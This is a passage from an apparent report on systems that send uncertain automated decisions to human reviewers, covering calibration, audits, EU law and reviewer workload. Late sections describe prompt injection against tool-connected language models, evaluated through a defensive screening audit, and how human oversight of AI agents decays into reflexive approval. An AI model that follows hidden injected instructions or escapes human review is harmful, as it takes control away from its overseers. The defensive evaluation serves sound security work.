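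Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, looked for the cause of uneven coverage in the confidence score. They gave three image models 5,794 pictures of land birds and waterbirds, some on the wrong background, and set a single threshold so that about 80% of the pictures were answered. Their usual score was the margin between the two best answers. With this score, the share of pictures answered in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Swapping the backgrounds changed the margin, so the score partly reflected whether bird and background matched.

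Using only the strength of the best answer cut the gaps to between 4 and 6 points and raised the overall error rate by about 2 points, which might be an acceptable trade-off. The results were worse on a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings. The same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it didn't narrow the coverage gap at all.

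Not every system shows a large gap between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. With abstention set at 20% overall, the abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for each gender. But it rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5–8 to 22–29% in years 9–11.

Low coverage may do a group less harm when a person reviews the cases the machine leaves undecided. A self-employed applicant whose case goes to staff waits longer and has to find more documents, but a caseworker looks at her file. A group with high coverage and unreliable scores may suffer most, because nobody checks the machine's wrong decisions.

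### Testing recalibration and shift on the Columbia River

Yu and colleagues tested many of these problems together. Their system predicted whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, would be warmer than 18°C on a given day, because water that warm can harm migrating salmon. It used weather and river-flow records for August to November from 1996 to 2024. They trained a set of tree-based classifiers on 1,086 days before 2011, kept 488 days from 2011 to 2014 for calibration, and tested on 1,208 later days. The classifiers were right on 92.7% of the test days.

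The illustrative penalties were 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If reviewers make no errors, the system should send a prediction of "safe" to review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of "warm" when its chance of being wrong is above 33%.

Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule, applied to the classifiers' own probabilities, with a second model they trained to predict the classifiers' mistakes. This risk model used six kinds of signal, including disagreement among the classifiers and how far a day's measurements were from the training data.

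| Policy, with perfect reviewers | Share of days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, with a threshold adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Risk model | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

The risk model ranked predictions slightly better than plain confidence did, giving a wrong prediction a higher risk than a correct one 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9%. It still cost more, because the decision depended on distinguishing risks just below 1% from those just above it, and the model was trained on 1,195 days with only about 98 errors.

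To measure how much recalibration helped, Yu and colleagues ran the test on 12 other classifiers and added a simple method that recalibrated each classifier's confidence separately for "warm" and "safe" predictions. This method beat the raw probabilities on six of the 12, and so did the full risk model. The difference in average cost between recalibration and the risk model was too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the risk model's gain probably came from recalibration, not from its extra signals. On a classifier they had deliberately made overconfident, the risk model cut the daily cost from 1.478 to 0.566. Recalibration clearly helps when scores are badly wrong, but a correction fitted to limited data can worsen scores that are already nearly right.

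Yu and colleagues next moved the system to ten other river stations without retraining it. Its predictions were wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, depending on the station, yet Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. The classifiers' confidence scores were high even for rivers outside the training data. A separate check on the distance between new measurements and the training data sent every day at every station to review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. The check works as an alarm, but sending every day to review leaves no decisions automated. With the number of reviews fixed instead, the risk model was hardly better than Chow's rule at choosing which days to send.

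The machine was right on 93.05% of the days that the risk model escalated. This is the break-even accuracy for reviewers, who must exceed it to make fewer mistakes than the machine on those days. In simulations, overall accuracy was 92.7% without review. It fell to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time.

The machine did slightly better on the escalated days than on all days because escalation took the cost of errors into account. A "safe" prediction with a 2% chance of error went to review because a miss was so expensive, although the machine was nearly always right about such days. The break-even figure of 93% is based on the number of mistakes, not their cost, so a reviewer below it could still save money by catching the expensive ones.

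The simulated reviewers made mistakes at random, so they were as likely to be wrong on easy days as on hard ones. The task was also simple, since a model given only the month was right 94.1% of the time. I would rely on the break-even rule, which is arithmetic, more than on the ranking of the methods.

### Missing labels and random audits

All these checks need correct answers, which staff establish only for escalated applicants. The office usually doesn't find out whether the 8,800 automated decisions were correct. A refused applicant may appeal, but someone who gets money she isn't entitled to has little reason to report it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the version in which a decision-maker sees the true outcome only for people it accepts, so fairness measured among them can be a misleading guide to fairness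 for everyone else. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem gets worse when a person chose the cases using information that isn't in the records.

If the office recalibrated on reviewed cases alone, it would learn about scores between 0.10 and 0.96 and have to guess about the rest. It would never find the 200 ineligible people at 0.97. The office can fix this by picking some automatic decisions at random and having someone establish the right answer. Auditing 2% of them adds 176 cases a day. If 176 of the day's 8,800 automatic decisions are wrong, the audit finds three or four of the errors on average, and each one it finds represents 50 wrong decisions.

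*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method that adjusts the threshold as it runs. An expert checks every case below a confidence threshold and a random share of those above it. The method aims to keep the share of the machine's errors that escape checking at a target, such as 10%. If the expert checks 5% of the cases above the threshold, each error found there counts as 20 and raises the threshold by 17 steps. An error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step, because the threshold had correctly sent that case to the expert. The method can also use the same audits to fit a running version of isotonic regression, which reduces the number of checks without affecting the guarantee.

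The guarantee holds however the data change, but it is weak at first. With a step size of 0.01 and 5% spot-checks, the escape rate is certain to be within one percentage point of the target only after the machine has made 12,000 errors. At the office, where the machine alone would get 536 of each day's 10,000 cases wrong, that takes about three weeks. For a system that rarely errs, it could take years. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right.

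How many cases should an audit include? If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an audit of 300 cases without an error shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. In general the limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, which means 3,000 clean cases for a limit of 0.1%. Each error found raises the number needed:

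| Errors found | Audited cases needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The office has to fix the size of the audit beforehand. If it kept adding cases until the result looked good, the 95% would no longer hold.

An office that expects 2% of its automatic decisions to be wrong would probably find about six errors in an audit of 300 cases. That result is compatible with any true error rate from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the office couldn't tell the 2% it planned for from the 3.6% it had. With 40 errors in 2,000 audited cases, the range narrows to 1.4% to 2.7%.

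Auditing is more efficient when the office concentrates on cases where mistakes would matter. Among 200 applicants who score 0.97, it should find about six who are ineligible if the score is right and about 20 if only 90% are actually eligible, so one or two days of auditing would reveal the error. When the office estimates its overall error rate, it must give these cases less weight because it sampled them at a higher rate. Conclusions about self-employed applicants need a separate sample, since 300 error-free cases from across the office might include only a few dozen self-employed people.

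Audits also need more care than ordinary reviews. If auditors were wrong 10% of the time, as the office's caseworkers are, they would report about 30 errors in 300 correct decisions.

### Checks for an indeterminate category

An office can combine these measurements to test whether its indeterminate category is useful. The last column applies the tests to the day in the first table, with caseworkers who are right 90% of the time.

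| Check | Result for the office |
|---|---|
| Among the lowest scores that the machine accepts, are enough applicants eligible? | No: 90%, when the costs require 96%, or 91% once reviewers' mistakes are included |
| Among the highest scores that it refuses, are few enough eligible? | Yes: 7%, when the limit is 10% |
| Would the machine be wrong more often on escalated cases than on the ones it decides? | Yes: 42% against 3.6% |
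| Are reviewers right more often than the machine on escalated cases? | Yes: 90% against 58% |
| What share of the machine's errors escape review? | 316 of 816, or 39% |

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports similar measures of errors caught and errors missed. The office needs to repeat the checks for each large group of applicants and whenever the rules or the mix of applications change. On this day, its third category passes the tests it could run on reviewed cases but fails the first test, which required auditing people it had already paid.

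## What happens to a case once it is sent to a person

So far, this report has treated a review at the benefits office as a single event that costs 4 and goes wrong 10% of the time. In practice, a review takes several steps, and a fault in any of them can waste it. The table shows these steps for one application with a score of 0.60 and a missing payslip.

| Step | What happens to the application | What goes wrong without the step |
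|---|---|---|
| Hold | The system sends neither a payment nor a refusal | The applicant gets an answer before anyone has looked |
| Record the reason | The system notes that the payslip is missing | The caseworker has to work out why she has the file |
| Choose a reviewer | The file goes to a caseworker who handles earnings | It sits with someone who can't settle it |
| Show the evidence | The caseworker sees the form, the documents and the rule in question | She judges a summary instead of the application |
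| Decide | She obtains the payslip and approves a payment, which the system must then make | Her answer is only advice |
| Log | The system stores her name, answer, reasons and the time | Nobody can check the decision later |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a person approves an action escalated by an AI agent, the software should carry out that action exactly as specified and no other. AI agents are programs that choose and take actions without a person approving each one. At the office, the caseworker would approve a payment of a stated sum to a named account, and if the account changed, the file would go back to her.

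Facts can also change while a case waits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents check their authority again at every sensitive action, especially after a delay. The same check makes sense before issuing a payment that a caseworker approved three weeks ago.

### Defaults and time limits

While a case waits, the system can provisionally allow the request, provisionally refuse it or suspend it. Suspending it often has the same effect as allowing or refusing it. A new benefit applicant whose case is on hold gets no money, just as if the office had refused her. Someone already on the benefit keeps getting paid if the office suspends only the decision, but not if it suspends the payments. The office therefore has to choose which outcome applies during the wait, much as an XACML enforcement point must be deny-biased or permit-biased.

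A time limit also needs a default outcome for when nobody responds. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, certain rules that the European Commission adopts enter into force if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Treating silence as consent is reasonable when both institutions know the deadline and have staff to read the rules, but a caseworker who hasn't responded may not have opened the file.

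Suppose 200 applications scoring 0.60 reach the time limit each day without being reviewed. If the system refuses them all and the scores are accurate, it turns away 120 eligible people. That costs 4,800, as much as all 1,200 of the day's reviews. Paying all 200 would cost 8,000, because 80 are ineligible. Refusal is the cheaper default, but either way the system decides cases it was least fit to decide. The office should log these as automatic decisions, which puts its true coverage at 90% rather than 88%. Alerting a supervisor before the limit expires would be better than relying on either default.

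### Whether the reviewer sees the machine's leaning

Showing the caseworker that the system's tentative answer is "eligible" may save her time, but it also makes her own answer less independent. This report covers experiments on this later, with the evidence on reviewers' errors. Even without them, there is reason for caution, since the system escalated the case because its tentative answer was too uncertain to act on.

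The reason for escalation is more useful to the caseworker than the system's leaning. A note such as "payslip missing" tells her what to look for without suggesting an answer. The office can also ask her to record her answer before she sees the score, then log any change. This takes longer, but the office learns how often the score changes her answer and whether the change is for the better.

### When the reviewer can't decide either

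A caseworker who has to answer yes or no will sometimes guess, and her guess will look like any other decision in the log. Letting her answer "indeterminate" is more honest, provided that somebody else then has to decide. If caseworkers handled 1,200 cases a day and passed on 10%, a senior colleague would receive 120. If she couldn't settle 10% of those, 12 would remain. A third reader with the same file is unlikely to know more, so a rule about who bears the burden of proof should settle the remaining cases.

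The EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, already forbids anyone to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so one person's doubt is enough to prevent action. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

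If two checkers must both confirm a match, each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches will be confirmed. But if each also fails to confirm 10% of true matches, 19% of true matches will be rejected. Requiring two confirmations therefore suits decisions where acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act.

### An irreversible payment

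Suppose the office owes an applicant a large sum in arrears and can't recover the money once it is paid. The office should keep the request suspended while it waits for review, and should never release the payment just because a time limit has expired.

Such a payment can merit review even when the automated system is confident. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions but keep human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact or novel, or where confidence is low. The cost calculation also supports reviewing high-impact payments. If a wrong payment costs 1,000 instead of 100, the upper threshold rises from 0.96 to 0.996 with a perfect reviewer, so even an applicant who scores 0.99 goes to staff. The office could also pay in instalments, which gives it time to notice a mistake before it has paid the full amount.

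### An emergency

A system might close a gas valve when its sensors suggest a leak. If it holds an uncertain case for ten minutes while an engineer looks, the gas keeps flowing. If each minute of a real leak does 100 units of harm, waiting does 1,000 units of harm when there is a leak. If an unnecessary shutdown does 50, closing the valve does less harm on average whenever the chance of a leak is above about 5%. In those cases, the system should close the valve first and let the engineer decide whether to reopen it.

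This works because a closed valve is safe and someone can open it again. An aircraft in flight or a patient's ventilator has no equivalent state, so a person has to decide beforehand what the machine should do. Blycha and colleagues cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that users lack the data to intervene in time. They compare deciding beforehand to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares, but they accept that rules written in advance can omit something that turns out to matter.

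### A reviewer with no extra information

A caseworker who has only the information the classifier had, and can't contact anyone, can outperform it only by judging the same facts better. The office can test whether she does by giving her past cases with known answers and checking whether she gets more than 57% right, since reviews aren't worthwhile at or below that accuracy.

It is usually better to give the caseworker a way to find out more. Under European data protection guidelines, as summarised in PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the person concerned. If the applicant can't supply the missing fact and the caseworker can't judge the case any better than the machine, the office should apply its default and call the result an automatic decision.

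### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent.

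If the legal basis for an automated decision is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A public benefits office would probably rely on a law instead, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

On a strict reading of Article 22, reviewing only the uncertain 12% of applications is not enough, because the test applies to each person separately. The machine refuses 2,800 applicants a day without any human decision, and caseworkers' review of other people's files doesn't help them. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, supports this reading in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which describes processing as automated where it happens without human intervention.

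One could read Article 22 more loosely and consider the whole process, in which people set the thresholds, review the doubtful cases and audit some of the rest. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, list this kind of selective automation among five complications in applying the article. They argue that courts and regulators will struggle to interpret it clearly and consistently. But the wording favours the strict reading, because the right belongs to an individual and concerns a decision about "him or her".

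Under the strict reading, the office can still use its system if it has a legal basis for the automatic decisions and safeguards for the people they affect. Alternatively, it could automate only approvals and send every refusal to staff, which would mean 4,000 reviews a day. The approvals would still have legal effects, but few people would contest them.

Escalated cases can also fall under Article 22 if the review is superficial. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) surveyed case law and concluded that processing can sometimes count as "solely automated" even when a person is involved. The guidelines that PANELFIT summarises require the reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision.

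The SCHUFA case concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders used. Research for Change's *Hidden Risks of Automated Decision-Making* identifies it as the first case in which the EU's Court of Justice addressed the scope of Article 22. The court held in 2023 that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. So if caseworkers simply follow the machine's leaning, the office could be making 10,000 automated decisions a day. Under the UK's separate version of the GDPR, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", taking into account how far profiling produced the decision.

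Article 22 may change. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text in the Council of the EU appeared to have dropped the proposed changes to the article. In June, while the Council was still reworking the wider reform, Barczentewicz (2026) criticised the reform in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* for leaving too much interpretation to regulators.

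### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 concerns how companies design high-risk AI systems, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation" and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

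On one reading of Article 14, reviewing only uncertain cases can be enough. The article requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, but has no general requirement that a person confirm every output. If it had one, the two-person rule for biometric matches would hardly need to state that someone must confirm them.

The stricter reading is based on overseers' power to override the system in any situation, including when its confidence is high. Overseers must also be able to detect anomalies, but staff who receive only indeterminate cases never see confident mistakes, such as the 200 wrong payments in the calibration example. The office could probably satisfy both readings without reviewing every case if staff can open and reverse any automatic decision and regularly check a random sample.

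These duties don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 sets the following dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including benefit eligibility | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

Otherwise, systems already in use before the first two dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A significant redesign would also make the duties apply sooner to a public authority's older system.

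Giving a caseworker the power to overrule a machine doesn't ensure she will use that power well. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. It argued that Article 14 might fail in public services such as police departments, where front-line staff apply the rules to individuals.

### How review becomes nominal

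A review desk can follow every step in the first table while its reviewers hardly examine the cases. Reid and colleagues describe how this happens when AI agents produce work faster than people can check it. Reviewers come to trust the output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. Some disengage altogether, and over time they can lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. All of this can happen unnoticed, long before a serious error gets through.

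Several agents also make the work harder to follow. The reasoning behind one request may be spread across several agents' records, so a reviewer can read every entry and still not understand why the request reached her. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each handover a readable summary of the task, its purpose and the agents involved. To test whether this helps, they propose asking reviewers to reconstruct finished cases and say where someone could have intervened.

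They also recommend a maximum workload per reviewer. If the workload exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add staff. Reviewers need the power to stop or undo the agents' actions as well as approve them.

An organisation can check whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping known errors into their queue. If the benefits office planted 50 faulty applications in a month and caseworkers caught 35, the detection rate would be 70%. This rate covers only the kinds of error the office thought to plant. The office can also have someone decide real past cases again with ample time, then compare those answers with the ones caseworkers gave under normal pressure. Reid and colleagues present both methods as possible controls but don't test how well they work.

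### Governing the escalation rate

Blycha and colleagues propose making the escalation rate part of an agent's legal mandate, a document in which a responsible person sets out what the agent may do. Software checks each action against the mandate before the agent takes it, and can allow, deny, forward or escalate it. The agent can't create, suppress or avoid an escalation. If there are too many escalations, the software narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. When an agent makes copies of itself, the limit applies to the whole group, and no agent may approve a request from a copy it created.

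When escalations surge, narrowing the agent's powers reduces reviewers' work, but some legitimate requests are then refused instead of reviewed. Requiring a second approver adds to the work. If escalations at the benefits office rose from 1,200 to 2,000 a day and each needed two people, staff would have to make 4,000 decisions a day. A second approver might protect a few large payments, but would be a poor response to a general overload.

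The design also includes a program that learns from reviewers' past decisions. It can on its own restrict an agent or require further approval, but it can't extend the agent's powers. If reviewers consistently approve one type of request, it can propose a standing permission, which the responsible person must approve once. This is risky if the earlier approvals were reflexive, because one more careless approval would remove review from all future requests of that type.

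Each approval is recorded against a named person, so an organisation can trace careless approvals afterwards. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not cover the quality of a reviewer's judgement, and they have not yet run the simulations that would measure how much their safeguards help.

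## How the escalation rate sets reviewers' workload

A limit on escalations is only useful if the office knows how many its staff can handle. That depends on how many cases arrive, what share of them the system escalates, and how long a caseworker needs for each one.

### Where the escalation rate comes from

Call an application a problem case if the machine would decide it wrongly, and a sound case if the machine would get it right. The system escalates some of each:

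escalation rate = (share of problem cases × detection rate) + (share of sound cases × false-escalation rate)

The detection rate is the share of problem cases that the system escalates, and the false-escalation rate is the share of sound cases it escalates. In the benefits office, the machine alone would get 536 of 10,000 applications wrong. The system escalates 360 of them, a detection rate of 67.2%. It also escalates 840 of the 9,464 sound cases, a false-escalation rate of 8.9%, so it escalates 1,200 applications in total.

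Suppose a better application form halves the number of problem cases. If the two rates stay the same, reviews fall only from 1,200 to 1,044 a day, because most of the reviewed cases were sound. Halving the false-escalation rate instead would cut reviews to 780.

False escalations matter even more when problems are rare. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for a lightweight screening model that checks work passed between AI agents. The model escalates doubtful work to a language model instead of a person, but the arithmetic is the same. On mathematics tasks, it flagged 95.3% of items with a planted error and 4.0% of items without one. On programming tasks, the figures were 91.3% and 6.7%. The table applies the mathematics rates to 10,000 cases.

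| Share of problem cases | Problem cases escalated | Sound cases escalated | Total | Share of escalations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,907 | 320 | 2,227 | 14% |
| 5% | 477 | 380 | 857 | 44% |
| 1% | 95 | 396 | 491 | 81% |
| 0.2% | 19 | 399 | 418 | 95% |

This screen would still escalate about 400 cases no matter how rare problems became. An office that buys a more accurate classifier but keeps the same screen may therefore save less review time than it expects.

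The measured rates are uncertain. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Some of the "false" flags may have been correct, since even on tasks with no planted error, the system's final answers were wrong on 2.7% of the mathematics tasks and 14.7% of the programming tasks.

### From escalations to hours

workload = volume × escalation rate × minutes per case

The office's 1,200 escalated cases a day take 100 hours to review at 5 minutes each. Sixteen caseworkers working 7 hours each have 112 hours, enough for 1,344 cases. If the escalation rate rises to 14%, reviewing the 1,400 escalated cases takes about 117 hours, and the backlog grows by 56 cases a day.

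The growing backlog is easy to miss at first because after 20 working days it is only 1,120 cases, less than a day's work. After 250 working days it is 14,000, and a new case waits more than ten working days. A desk with little spare capacity is also slow to clear a backlog. If the escalation rate returned to 12% after the first 20 days, the desk would need about eight days to catch up.

The time per case is the easiest figure to get wrong. An office that times its staff on ordinary applications will probably underestimate the time for escalated ones, which more often have missing documents or complicated facts. If escalated cases took 5.6 minutes instead of 5, the desk would have no spare time, and at 6 minutes it would need 120 hours. Reading times in breast cancer screening, covered later, provide some field evidence on this.

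Cutting the number of escalations may save less time than expected, because some reviews take longer than others. Suppose an office reviews 400 applicants at each of three scores, and a review takes 3 minutes at a score of 0.90, 8 minutes at 0.60 and 4 minutes at 0.20, for an average of 5. If the office stops reviewing the applicants at 0.20, reviews fall by 33% but hours fall by only 27%, from 100 to about 73.

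### Utilisation and waiting

Utilisation is the work arriving at reviewers divided by their capacity. For the office it is 100/112, or 89%. Above 100% the backlog grows without limit, but waits become long well before that.

The standard formula for a queue with one reviewer is

average wait = average review time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

It assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. With 5-minute reviews, it gives these waits:

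| Utilisation | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Waits rise steeply with utilisation because a reviewer can't save up idle time. Ten idle minutes now don't help when six cases arrive together an hour later. A reviewer at 50% utilisation soon catches up after such a cluster, but at 95% the next cluster often arrives before the first is cleared.

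Sharing one queue among all 16 caseworkers greatly shortens waits, because a case then waits only when everyone is busy. At 89% utilisation, the formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of under 2 minutes, compared with about 42 minutes if each caseworker had her own queue. Waits in the shared queue also rise steeply, but at a higher utilisation. If the escalation rate went from 12% to about 13.2%, utilisation would reach 98% and the average wait would be about 14 minutes, more than eight times as long. At 14%, cases would arrive faster than the caseworkers could review them, so the average wait would keep growing.

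A 14-minute wait hardly matters for a benefit claim, though it would matter for a card payment. The benefits office mainly needs spare capacity. A 17th caseworker would raise capacity to 119 hours, which covers the 117 hours needed at a 14% escalation rate. Utilisation would still be 98%, so a few sick days or a busy Monday would start a backlog.

### Sending fewer cases when the queue is long

If a review delays every case behind it, it causes more total delay when the queue is longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this problem for a language model that can pass questions to an expert. They prove that the best rule compares the expected loss from a wrong automatic answer with the loss from the review itself plus the future delay it causes. As the queue grows, an answer needs a higher chance of being wrong to justify a review.

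The main tests set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. If waiting carried no penalty, a review would be worthwhile whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%. Under the formula, the waiting penalty lowers that limit to at most 69%, even when the queue is empty.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. This is the selective labels problem again, with the added difficulty that the expert's answers arrive late. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm starts from a low estimate of accuracy, so it sends more cases to the expert at first. With a higher estimate, a system might stop sending one kind of case after a few lucky correct answers, and then never receive the expert answers needed to correct the estimate. Saketos and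 colleagues prove that, as cases accumulate, their algorithm's average loss per case approaches that of a system that knew the accuracies from the start.

The tests simulated 100,000 arrivals drawn from sets of mathematics and medical questions. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. A rule that trusted the models' confidence had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best learning algorithm, measured against the best possible policy. Accounting for the queue gave no advantage when the expert finished every case before the next one arrived.

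The simulated expert was always right and spent no longer on hard cases than on easy ones. Saketos and colleagues suggest varying the review time in future work. This could change the rule considerably, because if the least certain cases also take longest, each one delays more of the other cases. The rule also treats identical applicants differently on busy and quiet days, as a fixed review budget does.

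A simpler approach is to fix the share of cases that each reviewer or model receives. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the most accurate way to assign each case is then to subtract a "shadow price" from each one's expected accuracy and choose whichever has the highest result. With one person and one model, the person gets the cases where her advantage over the model is largest. For the benefits office's limit of 800 reviews, the shadow price was the 4 to 6 added to each review's stated cost.

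Even when reviewers receive a fixed share of applications, their workload changes with volume. If staff receive 12% of applications and volume rises from 10,000 to 12,000 a day, their daily caseload rises from 1,200 to 1,440, which is 96 more than they can handle. An office whose volume varies needs to limit the number of cases sent to reviewers or, better, the hours those cases take.

### A second automated stage

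A second automated stage can also shorten the queue by settling some of the escalated cases. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, which screens text for hidden instructions that could hijack a language model connected to outside tools. The system can allow a text, block it or send it to a person. They ran it on 5,000 texts (3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts), first alone and then with a second stage in which a small language model examined some of the doubtful texts.

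| Result | Without second stage | With second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Sent to a person | 3,424 (68.5%) | 1,932 (38.6%) |
| Blocked | 51 | 1,543 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 23 (1.51%) | 72 (4.73%) |

The second stage took 1,492 texts out of the human queue and blocked all of them. Of these, 1,443 were attacks and 49 were harmless, so it blocked one harmless text for about every 30 reviews it saved. If a review took 5 minutes, this would save about 124 hours of work, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş didn't measure reviewers' time.

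The second stage never allowed a text. Its language model classified 90 texts as harmless, but a rule in the software kept them all in the queue. Releasing them would have let through 57 harmless texts and 33 attacks.

The 1.51% baseline results from a mistake in the set-up. A check designed for the system's output ran on the beginning of the input and blocked all 23 of those harmless texts, mostly because of words such as "password". The increase of 49 is therefore more informative than the ratio between the two percentages.

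A bigger problem is that attacks made up 70% of the test, far more than most systems would see. If they made up 1% of traffic, and the system blocked and escalated attacks and harmless texts at the same rates as in the test, the second stage would cut the human queue from 11.0% of traffic to 7.4%. But 88% of the texts it removed from the queue would be harmless ones it had wrongly blocked, compared with 3% in the test. An organisation should do this calculation with its own share of problem cases before it adds a second stage.

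Even those figures may be too favourable. About two-thirds of the test texts were wrapped in one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether the text was an attack. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same harmless texts with and without a template, the system blocked or escalated 3.2% of the wrapped texts and 21.2% of the unwrapped ones. Real traffic has no such templates, so its false-escalation rate could be much higher.

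### Counting "review" as "blocked"

Researchers often convert "review" to yes or no so that they can compare a three-way system with detectors that give only those two answers. The audit shows how much it matters which answer they choose.

| Measure | Without second stage | With second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts counted as blocked, if "review" counts as "blocked" | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| Attacks counted as blocked, if "review" counts as "blocked" | 94.77% | 94.77% |
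| Harmless texts blocked, if only real blocks count | 1.51% | 4.73% |
| Attacks blocked, if only real blocks count | 0.80% | 42.28% |

If "review" counts as "blocked", a text that changes from "review" to "blocked" keeps the same label. The two versions therefore look identical, although one sends 1,492 more texts to human reviewers. A supplier could use this method to report that its system catches 95% of attacks without mentioning that staff must read more than two-thirds of the traffic.

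If only outright blocks are counted, the version without a second stage looks nearly useless, since it blocks under 1% of attacks by itself. Its false-alarm rate also looks low, because it sends 155 harmless texts to human review instead of blocking them.

Counting every review as a block assumes that reviewers refuse everything, and ignoring reviews assumes that they let everything through. An evaluation should report all three outcomes separately for problem cases and sound cases. The office can then estimate the size of its own review queue, and combine the results with its own reviewers' accuracy to estimate system error.

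### Approvers in shared data spaces

A data space lets organisations exchange data under agreements that software enforces. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposes a design in which AI agents can draft changes to the rules, but only a person can approve them. First publications always get closer review, and so do other drafts that a checker flags as risky.

Lee and Lee simulated whether a central pool of approvers could keep up. The pool is stable as long as

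participants × drafts each × share needing closer review ≤ approvers × reviews each

They assumed that each approver could do 20 reviews per period. With their stricter checker and 0.2 drafts per participant per period, one approver could serve 100 to 138 participants, depending on how many drafts were first publications. With one draft per participant, one approver could serve 20 to 28. In the simulation at the lowest draft rate, three approvers kept up with 200 participants but had a growing backlog with 500.

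The simulation agreed with the inequality in all 1,008 scenarios. This checks the arithmetic more than it tests approvers, because arrivals and capacity were constant and no people took part. With random arrivals, a pool at its limit would have very long waits. Keeping utilisation at 85% would lower the number of participants per approver from 100–138 to 85–117. The inequality also counts each draft as one review, but the design sends flagged drafts to two approvers. If both read the whole draft, the pool would have to be twice as large.

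The stricter checker escalated 71.1% of a constructed set of 380 drafts, most of them attacks. Lee and Lee estimate that if 99% of drafts were harmless, and 2% of those changed how sensitive a data field was considered, the checker would escalate 2.8% of all drafts. Because harmful drafts would be rare, about 70% of the escalations would come from harmless ones.

In another simulated set-up, each participant reviews its own drafts, and the central pool receives only those that change shared definitions. If such changes made up 2% of drafts, three central approvers could serve 5,000 participants producing 0.6 drafts each. At 21%, they could serve only 476. Nobody has measured the real share, and participants would still need staff for the reviews that the central pool no longer does.

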